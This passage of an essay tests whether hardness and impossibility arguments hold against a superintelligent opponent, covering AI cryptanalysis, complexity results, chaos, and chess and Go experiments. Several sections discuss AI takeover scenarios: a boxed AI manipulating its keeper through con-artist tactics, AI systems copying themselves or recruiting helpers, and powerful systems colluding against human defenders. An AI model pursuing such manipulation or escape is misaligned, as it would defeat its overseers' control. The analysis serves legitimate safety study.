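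HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognise a familiar grid after somebody has disguised it. Grids have symmetries. A square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could use a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice if they could find it efficiently, but had not settled whether anyone could. Mythos found one, and it saved work in very roughly the way that knowing the two halves of a wallpaper pattern mirror each other saves someone from searching both.

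The person running the experiment knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided as a target. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are the sizes proposed for use (The Hacker News, 2026). The estimated number of operations needed to recover a private key fell as follows.

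| Version | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 8 × 10³¹ times |

Anthropic describes this as cutting the effective key size in half, though the exponents fall by only 28 to 41 per cent. The small version is now easy to break, and the attack succeeded against it. The larger versions are still far out of reach, since a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years to perform 2¹⁰⁸ of them. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and restoring the intended security would have meant doubling its key size. Keyfactor, a security company, reports that the designers withdrew it from the competition.

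The experts had been wrong about how much computation the best attack needed, but not about whether anyone could forge a HAWK signature in practice. Their mistake matters because the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools than anyone had made before. Two years of review had not exhausted the methods that reviewers already knew, and finding what they had missed took patience more than superior intelligence.

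HAWK, however, is an imperfect example of AI overturning settled opinion, because NIST runs its competitions so that people will find flaws before anyone depends on a design. Human experts had already broken several candidates. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate that could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

### The cipher that held

Mythos had less success with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a symmetric cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that experts have studied more than almost any other. The version with 128-bit keys scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Because nobody can break all ten, researchers attack shortened versions to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos sped up the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of between 200 and 800.

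Even the improved attack is impractical. The attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack does not work on the full cipher. People had already published attacks on seven rounds, so the new one is a modest improvement on earlier work.

At first Mythos would not try, and wrote that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems because they think them impossible, and then had to discourage it from looking for simple attacks or switching to another cipher. It found the main idea after three more days. In total it generated about a billion tokens, which are fragments of words.

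Because so many experts had failed, the model had inferred that further effort was pointless, as people do from a hardness assumption. It was right that there was nothing easy to find. But a tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not improve on the published attacks.

Less popular ciphers fared worse. LEA, a cipher for small, low-powered devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, although Anthropic is still working out why some keys are harder to recover. That reduces the number of messages by a factor of more than 10²⁰, whereas the model's improvement on AES was a factor of less than a thousand. The full 24 rounds of LEA remain unbroken.

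That difference supports the traditional view of evidence in cryptography. Years of failed attacks by experts are some evidence that a cipher will resist even a new kind of attacker, and the evidence is stronger when more experts have tried. A designer who chose AES because so many people had attacked it made a better choice than one who chose a cipher just because nobody had broken it.

A broader test gives a similar picture. CryptanalysisBench, which Schneier described in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), has 191 tasks, most of them based on designs submitted to four NIST competitions. Its makers tried five leading models:

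- On designs that people already knew how to break in practice, the models succeeded with between 65 and 86 per cent.
- On designs with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength, and between 24 and 61 weakened versions.
- Among the new discoveries was a mistake in the published security proof of a design called KINDI.

The last of these matters for proofs that rest on hardness assumptions. If the argument from the assumption to the cipher's security contains a mistake, the cipher may fail even though the mathematical problem is as hard as everybody thought.

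People now struggle to check what the models find. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it against the small version and seeing whether it recovers the key. The model took a week to find the AES attack, but because that attack can't be run, two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. A defender may therefore have to decide whether to replace a cipher before anyone has confirmed that the attack on it works.

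### Lattices with too much structure

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about two cryptographic standards in use, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST published both in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, is built into browsers such as Chrome and Safari and into the messaging services Signal and iMessage, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. ML-DSA, which is used for signatures, is less widespread.

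Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern allows smaller keys and faster calculations. As Ryan explains, the most practical attacks ignore the pattern, and experts had assumed that a structured lattice was about as hard to break as an unstructured one. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), an independent researcher who had reviewed the work said it came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

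The surprise was how slowly the number of steps in the attack grows with n, the size of each structured component in the lattice. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, raising n from 256 to 1,024 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. The new algorithm is quasi-polynomial, which means its number of steps grows more like n raised to the power log₂ n. That is 2⁶⁴ when n is 256 and only 2¹⁰⁰ when n is 1,024, so a designer who made n larger would gain much less security than expected.

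Taken alone, 2⁶⁴ would be alarming, but the formula leaves out other factors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where k is the number of components and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The omitted factors must therefore multiply the exponent of 64 by more than 15. (NPR gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of quantum bits the computer would need, but CIRG was counting operations.) Against the versions in use, the new attack is much slower than attacks that were already known and already impractical. Nor do the standards become stronger by raising n. They keep it at 256 and add components.

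Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more alarmed before he had seen the paper. He wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After the paper came out, he added an update saying that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anybody could reduce the overhead of extra components (reprinted in Tsai 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

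Years earlier, Aaronson had asked why the standards used structured lattices when a less structured problem would have worked with longer keys, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His question reflected the deeper half of the security mindset. The designers assumed that lattice problems are hard and that the added structure does not help an attacker. They could have dropped the second assumption, but they kept it because the structure made the system faster and nobody had shown that the assumption was false.

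People relied on that absence of evidence until shortly before the discovery. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quoted a writer who did not consider the risk of ML-KEM severe, because no known attack exploited its structure to outperform a general lattice attack at the sizes in use. That is still strictly true, but the writer offered it as a reason for confidence, and five months later an AI system had found that the structure could be exploited at larger sizes. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect further improvements soon, but does not know whether they will ever affect the sizes in use.

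The same release also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Three other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that only attempts by people with the best AI models could make us trust cryptography more.

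But this works only if the attempts are made public, because an attacker who found a flaw and kept quiet would leave the same public record as one who found nothing. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

### Two locks of different makes

CIRG advised organisations to keep replacing their old encryption, since a quantum computer could break it with far less effort than the new attack requires. It also recommended choosing the highest security level available, designing systems so that a cipher can be replaced quickly, and using hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. On 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards after reviewing the research, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

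CIRG wants a hybrid to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery does not break both. This distinguishes it from Coral's seven keys or the amateur's twenty ciphers in a row, which it might seem to resemble. The failures are still not fully independent when the attacker is an AI whose general mathematical ability is improving, because the same improvement could help it attack both schemes.

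Schneier recommended hybrid systems and replaceable ciphers in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), after a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography and reviewers found a fatal mistake in it. He asked readers to imagine how different things would be if nobody had noticed the mistake.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda accepts hybrids for setting up keys, where they are fairly easy, but not for signatures. He argues that combining ML-DSA with an older signature scheme takes time, adds complexity, and helps only if somebody breaks ML-DSA with an ordinary computer. The November result doesn't weaken his argument, because it requires a quantum computer that would also break the older scheme. A hybrid would protect against it only if both schemes resisted quantum computers. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason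 to pay attention* that NIST has chosen HQC, a possible partner for ML-KEM that uses different mathematics.

Valsorda also writes that two more years of use had brought significant confidence in structured lattices. The failed attacks in those years were mostly by people, so they are weaker evidence of security now that AI systems are also trying.

### Assumptions that fell and bounds that rose

AI systems have also tested the general theory behind hardness assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but according to ETH, every method must take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. ETH was among the most widely used assumptions in the field. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced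 that its model had refuted it.

Anyone who had treated ETH as a law of nature was wrong, but its refutation made no practical puzzle easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices or conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. The refutation did have one consequence for cryptography. CIRG mentions that researchers have used it to design slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices.

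The disproof of ETH also ruled out a stronger version that Fortnow had discussed in 2016. But the Unique Games Conjecture, which he had also discussed, turned out to be true. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in October, among solutions to 372 major open problems. The company's models had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems they were given.

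In November AI systems proved something that mathematicians had hardly ever managed, an unconditional lower bound. This is a proof that no method, known or unknown, can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. The result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but there is a shortcut for the determinant. Anthropic's proof, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes, establishes that there is no comparable shortcut for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. For an n × n table, the number of operations is at least about

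2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

where c is a constant. OpenAI published its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, later the same day.

No intelligence can get around this lower bound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. The formula equals n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3). If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the bound for a table with a million rows is about n^2.7, which is less work than multiplying two such tables in the ordinary way. The power grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but only for enormous tables. Lower bounds like this one and attacks like the quantum algorithm both describe what happens as problems grow, but a defender needs to know what happens at the size in use.

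Another proof from that week bears more directly on checking an untrusted machine's work. OpenAI's models had already found a way to multiply two n × n tables in about n^2.25 steps, beating the n^2.37 that people had reached. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported that the models had proved that no method can use a smaller power. Freivalds's test can check a product in only about n² steps. For large enough tables, then, checking a product will always take fewer steps than computing it, however capable the machine that computes it.

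Encryption has no such guarantee, because nobody has settled the larger question of P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. If it were, public-key encryption would be impossible, since anyone can check a guess at a private key. Most experts believe it isn't. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after ETH was refuted, then raised it to 96 because of VP ≠ VNP. He felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow disagreed in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

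A proof that P and NP differ would not prove any particular cipher safe. It would show that some problems have hard cases, but a cipher needs a problem whose randomly chosen cases are nearly all hard. Factoring might also turn out to be easy even if the hardest problems in NP are not.

### Can defenders run out of bugs?

Attackers rarely target the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, because the programs around it are easier to attack, as an expert remarked in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. By July 2026, Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws without human help in almost every piece of software Anthropic tried it on. The software included several major encryption libraries, whose programmers had made mistakes in implementing sound algorithms.

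This could favour defenders in the long run. A program of fixed size contains a finite number of bugs, so a defender with enough AI testers might find and repair them all. Anderson's imaginary program, with a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find on average, allows a rough calculation. After t hours of testing, the expected number of bugs left is

1,000,000 × e^(−t / 1,000,000,000).

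After a year of testing, Brian's 10 million hours of work leave about 990,000 bugs for Paddy to find. If AI systems could do the equivalent of 13.8 billion hours of testing, only about one bug would remain. After 18.4 billion hours, there would be about a 1% chance that any remained, so Paddy would probably find nothing however long he searched.

The calculation assumes that Brian's testers would eventually find every bug. A more capable attacker may recognise flaws that those testers would never find with more testing of the same kind, just as experts examined HAWK for two years without using the symmetry. The finite-bugs argument is therefore strongest when attacker and defender have equally good AI, and weakest when the attacker is much more capable than any tool the defender can trust.

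It also assumes that Brian repairs a bug as soon as he finds it. Anthropic says that models already find so many bugs that people struggle to sort, confirm and fix them. Customers then have to install each repair, and until they do, the published repair can show attackers where to look. Programmers also keep writing new code with new bugs, so the number of bugs is finite on any given day but keeps changing. Defenders have one advantage with new code because they can test it before anyone else sees it.

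By November 2026, criminals and spies had used AI mainly to do more of what they already did. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attacks by people using AI agents rise markedly since September. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

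For most organisations, then, AI has made obsolete their estimates of what attackers can afford, rather than of what attackers can invent. In 2025, a firm could reasonably leave a minor weakness alone because exploiting it would have taken a skilled person a week. Attackers may now be able to try it for a few dollars. However, the agency could describe only the attacks that somebody had noticed, and novel ones would be the hardest to notice.

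## Do physics, data and starting resources limit what any intelligence can do?

Some impossibility claims rest on facts about the world rather than on a proof about a model. A defender may say that no opponent, however intelligent, has enough energy to try every key, can foresee events a year ahead, or can win a contest after starting with almost nothing. These claims are often true of the method the defender has in mind, but an opponent may be able to reach the same goal another way.

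### The energy needed to try every key

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. Empty space is at about 2.7 K, and an attacker who wanted anything colder would have to spend energy on refrigeration. At that temperature, erasing one bit costs at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

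Suppose an attacker wants to try all 2²⁵⁶ keys of a cipher, and each attempt erases only one bit. The attacker needs at least

2²⁵⁶ × 2.6 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules.

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so this would take its entire output for about 2.5 × 10²⁰ years, or 18 billion times the age of the universe.

Halving the exponent to 2¹²⁸ attempts lowers the minimum to 8.8 × 10¹⁵ joules, or about 2.4 terawatt-hours, which a large nuclear reactor generates in a little over three months. A quantum computer could achieve this reduction with Grover's algorithm, a search method that finds one key among N in roughly √N steps. Real computers use vastly more energy than the minimum, so 2¹²⁸ attempts are still impractical, but Landauer's bound no longer rules them out.

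The bound also applies only to erasing. In 1973 Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed that a computer can do any calculation in steps that can be run backwards, without erasing its working along the way. In principle, such a machine could use as little energy as its builders liked, provided it ran slowly enough. But it would still have to take every step, and a trillion machines that each tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 4 × 10³⁹ years to get through 2²⁵⁶ keys. So it is still true that nobody can try every key, but because of the number of steps rather than the heat.

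Attackers seldom try every key. The AI-designed attack on HAWK-512 lowered the exponent by 42, and an attacker who can time the replies of Yudkowsky's fortress can find a 20-character password in at most 5,120 guesses. Neither attack comes near the physical limits on brute force, because neither tries every possibility.

### Prediction and steering

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no superintelligence could do this, even with unlimited computing power, because many systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. After about ten days, for example, past averages for a place are a better guide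 to its weather than a detailed forecast.

Suppose somebody measures a system with an initial error d₀, and the error grows at a rate λ. After a time t, it is

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt).

The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance D. Setting d(t) equal to D and taking logarithms gives the horizon, the time for which prediction works:

t = (1/λ) × ln(D / d₀).

Better instruments reduce the initial error d₀, but the prediction horizon depends only on the logarithm of d₀. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ to the horizon. Since the error doubles every ln(2)/λ, that is about ten doubling times. If the error doubles every hour, a thousandfold improvement adds about ten hours of useful prediction, and the next ten hours require another thousandfold improvement.

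Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. At that rate, a player who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A player who knows it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, can predict about 12.

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that will bring it back to them, instead of trying to predict 12 bounces. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that a machine could beat people at pinball by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table in this way, or by reacting faster.

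An agent that can keep acting can also control things it cannot predict far ahead. Suppose that an error doubles every second, and the agent has to keep it below 8 centimetres but can correct it only to within 1 centimetre. By making a correction every three seconds, the agent can control the error indefinitely without ever predicting more than three seconds ahead. People balance a broomstick on one hand in a similar way, although nobody could say an hour beforehand which way the stick would lean.

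AI Impacts considers a story in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this in advance, because the chain would pass through too many chaotic systems. The AI probably couldn't find the perfect sentence by simulating its keeper's brain either. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors that typically grow severalfold within a second, so even a very accurate copy would soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers suppose.

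But a confidence trickster can manipulate people without simulating their brains. The trickster watches the victim's face and tries something else when the victim looks doubtful, which takes quick reactions rather than long-range prediction. Nor does the trickster need to know which victim will give in, just as a casino can predict its yearly profit without predicting each spin of the roulette wheel. An AI that could approach thousands of people might need only one to agree.

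Chaos therefore protects a keeper much less in a two-hour conversation like those in Yudkowsky's games than when the AI can send only one short message and never learns how the keeper reacted.

### What a falling apple reveals

An opponent needs information to reason from, however quickly it thinks, so a defender might try to keep it ignorant. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a story that illustrates how little protection this might give. On an Earth where the average person is as clever as today's best students, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, encoding a picture of about four million bits. A new picture comes every ten years. From the first few, scientists work out that the senders live in a five-dimensional space, and then much of its physics. The senders think far more slowly than people do, and humanity eventually tricks them and escapes into their world.

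Yudkowsky concluded that people use evidence very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not be the leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that such inferences have a limit, because one bit of evidence cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Singling out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least n bits. A single picture can far exceed that minimum. If a theory's equations took 8,000 bits to write down, a four-million-bit picture would contain about 500 times as many bits as were needed to pick them out. But he adds that a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it is not correlated.

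titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that the picture would fail to meet that condition. Consider two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law, they attract each other with a force of

(6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds, this attraction would move each apple about a nanometre, or a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre because of an error in calculating the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. In the video, the apples fall side by side and show no sign of attracting each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture is somewhere out of view.

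It could choose simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is far smaller still, and astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of an eclipse to detect it. titotal illustrates the essay with pictures of an apple and of grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics programs that contain neither theory.

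Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. He wrote only that the AI would have general relativity in mind, but titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. The weaker claim is easier to defend, especially since Einstein started from the thought that gravity feels the same as being in an accelerating spaceship. But having a theory on a long list is of little practical use until an observation favors it over the others. In Yudkowsky's story, people escape only after the aliens let them onto the alien internet, where they read the results of experiments they could not have done themselves.

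A defender can rely on an opponent's ignorance of a fact that has left no trace in anything the opponent can observe. The key to a one-time pad is the ideal case, and a password someone chose by rolling dice is nearly as good. Ignorance is a poor defence for anything in a textbook. titotal agrees that no real AI would have as little information as one that had seen only two pictures.

### Hard problems and good enough answers

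Another argument for a limit comes from the theory of computation. Many useful problems are NP-hard, and all known methods of solving them exactly take exponentially longer, in the worst cases, as the problems grow. One example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem. If every extra city doubled the work, a machine with a thousand times more computing power could handle only about ten more cities.

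The technology writer Ramez Naam used a similar argument against the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as those makers, or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. More recently, Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes computational complexity as a firmer basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do.

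In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies that Naam's AI could make an equally intelligent machine with almost no effort by copying itself. Gwern's wider objection is that the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Programmers have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible one, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

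An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at recognising its surroundings can follow lines painted on the floor. A small advantage at each step can also add up to a large one. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives the program an expected 94 per cent of the points in a single game. Without draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

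These replies work well against a general claim that complexity will keep AI weak, but less well against the claim that a cipher will hold, because the defender chooses the problem. A good cipher makes nearly every randomly chosen key hard to find, so the attacker can't count on getting an easy case. A nearly correct key is also useless, whereas a nearly shortest route is almost as good as the shortest. The attacker can still change the problem by stealing the key or bribing whoever holds it. Gwern lists ways America's National Security Agency did this, such as intercepting computers in the post and bugging them.

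### Long plans and relative power

Chaos may also limit the value of intelligence in long-term strategy. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that superior information processing matters less the further ahead a plan extends. Nobody can test a company's ten-year strategy in advance the way an engineer can test a bridge design, because the strategy's success depends on many people whose reactions are hard to predict.

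As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on the kind of ability these tests measure, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent.

They also think that people misdescribe the contest, because a hostile AI with long-term plans would face humans with AI engineers and advisers of their own. They ask readers to imagine two rival firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI staff, and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage.

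AI Impacts thinks the Swedish figures have another explanation. Intelligence could be useful to chief executives at every level, but companies may accept a little less of it in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. The figures also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about an AI far outside it. A commenter on the essay made the more basic objection that an AI needs to find only one kind of long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists. Yudkowsky places the same burden of proof on the designer of a secure system.

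In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak (2025) relies less on the limits of intelligence and argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, by his account, has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world if somebody had moved it 200 years into the past, but today it is poor and isolated because others are far stronger. He concedes that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if no others opposed it. But he thinks people could survive a hostile one if most superintelligences were working to protect them.

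Barak suggests measuring intelligence roughly by computing power and comparing how much of it goes to attack and to defence. If defenders have ten times as much as attackers, they can keep order when each unit spent on attack takes five units of defence to match, but not when it takes 20. He expects large attacks to become disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing them in many small attacks. He also expects friendly systems to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

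With this argument, the defender only has to claim that a superintelligence could not do something against so much opposition, not that it could not do it at all. But nobody knows how much more effective attack might be than defence, and any estimate has to hold for the worst kind of attack. The argument also assumes that most of the powerful systems are on the defenders' side. If those systems share a flaw, or gain more by cooperating with one another than with the defenders, the defenders may have far less computing power than they think.

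### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, people have measured how large an advantage in resources makes up for a disadvantage in skill. Leela Chess Zero, a program much stronger than any human, plays some games at odds, starting without one or more of its pieces. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost ten against grandmasters when it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero (2024) reported that a network specially trained for such games beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to two, with two draws.

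Others did little better in fast games. Leela Chess Zero (2025) reported that the grandmaster Awonder Liang, with an extra knight, won one game, drew seven and lost six, with all his losses in the games with three minutes each. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost by 14 to 2 with an extra knight. He then lost by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, which surprised him, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. But he drew a match of even faster games in which the program had no queen.

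Extra time helps people a great deal. Playing slow games with an extra knight, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela Chess Zero 4 to 3 with one game left, according to Kaufman, quoted in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) allows a more careful comparison because it gives results at rook odds for both fast and slow games.

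| | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | a mixed field of masters and club players |
| Average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Usual time for the human | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move |
| Program's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Human share of the points | 25% | 29% |

A player rated 2714 would normally win about 96 per cent of the points against one rated 2166. Here the weaker players did slightly better against the program because they had far longer to think, while the program played quickly in both cases. Even so, nobody won a slow game at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90. The program kept the position complicated until they made a serious mistake.

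In 2026 the chess program Leela gave up its queen in exchange for only a knight, and the organisers offered $300 to the first strong player to beat it over 30 games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

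So resources can make up for a lack of skill, but the amount needed is hard to guess. For decades, nearly everyone assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent. The amount also changes as programs improve and depends on how much time the human players have. If the disadvantage is large enough, skill cannot help. A player with only a king will lose to anyone who has a king and queen and knows the standard method, because no legal move prevents it. But a rook is not nearly a large enough advantage to guarantee a win in this way, at least in fast games.

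### Weak programs that beat strong ones

Experiments with the board game Go give more reason for hope. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. One of these programs won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it was weak enough for amateurs to beat.

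The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only partly, as it still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

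A better player can therefore lose to a worse one, as in rock-paper-scissors. This counts against the idea that the more intelligent side must win, but the attackers had an important advantage. They could give a copy of KataGo's network any position and see how it would respond. The copy never learned from its defeats, and the attacking program could practise against it for as long as its trainers wished. Training the attacking program took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

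KataGo's developer began training it on examples of the trick, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this and two other defences worked. The newly trained KataGo could beat the original attacker. But after further training, a new attacker using a larger ring won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat an earlier version with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

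Tseng and colleagues then ran a nine-round arms race in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker learned to beat the defender. The final defender could handle all the earlier attackers, but a new one trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender beat it in 81 per cent of games at a moderate level of search. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one did not remove the weakness either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, and people found all of them easy to defend against.

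These results suggest that a very capable hostile AI may have weaknesses that simpler programs can find, which would help a defender. But an AI that guards a system may have such weaknesses too, and training it on known attacks may do little more than extend the kind of forbidden list that Ranum criticised.

### From the board to the world

The chess results show that a large material advantage is not always enough to win, and the Go results show that a stronger player does not always beat a weaker one. But we can't work out from games how many soldiers, dollars or computers would make up for a given difference in intelligence.

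Players in games such as chess have to obey the rules, whereas an AI acting in the real world might earn money, recruit helpers or copy itself onto more computers. Its starting resources would then limit it only for a while. People could also do things that chess forbids, such as cutting off the electricity before the AI has gained anything.

The advantage a defender needs may also depend on its goal. The chess prize went to whoever won more games than they lost, and players found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually allowed a draw by repetition when it was far behind. Keepers of a boxed AI only have to avoid losing, which should require a smaller advantage than winning. But they usually also want useful work from the AI, and every answer they act on gives it some influence.

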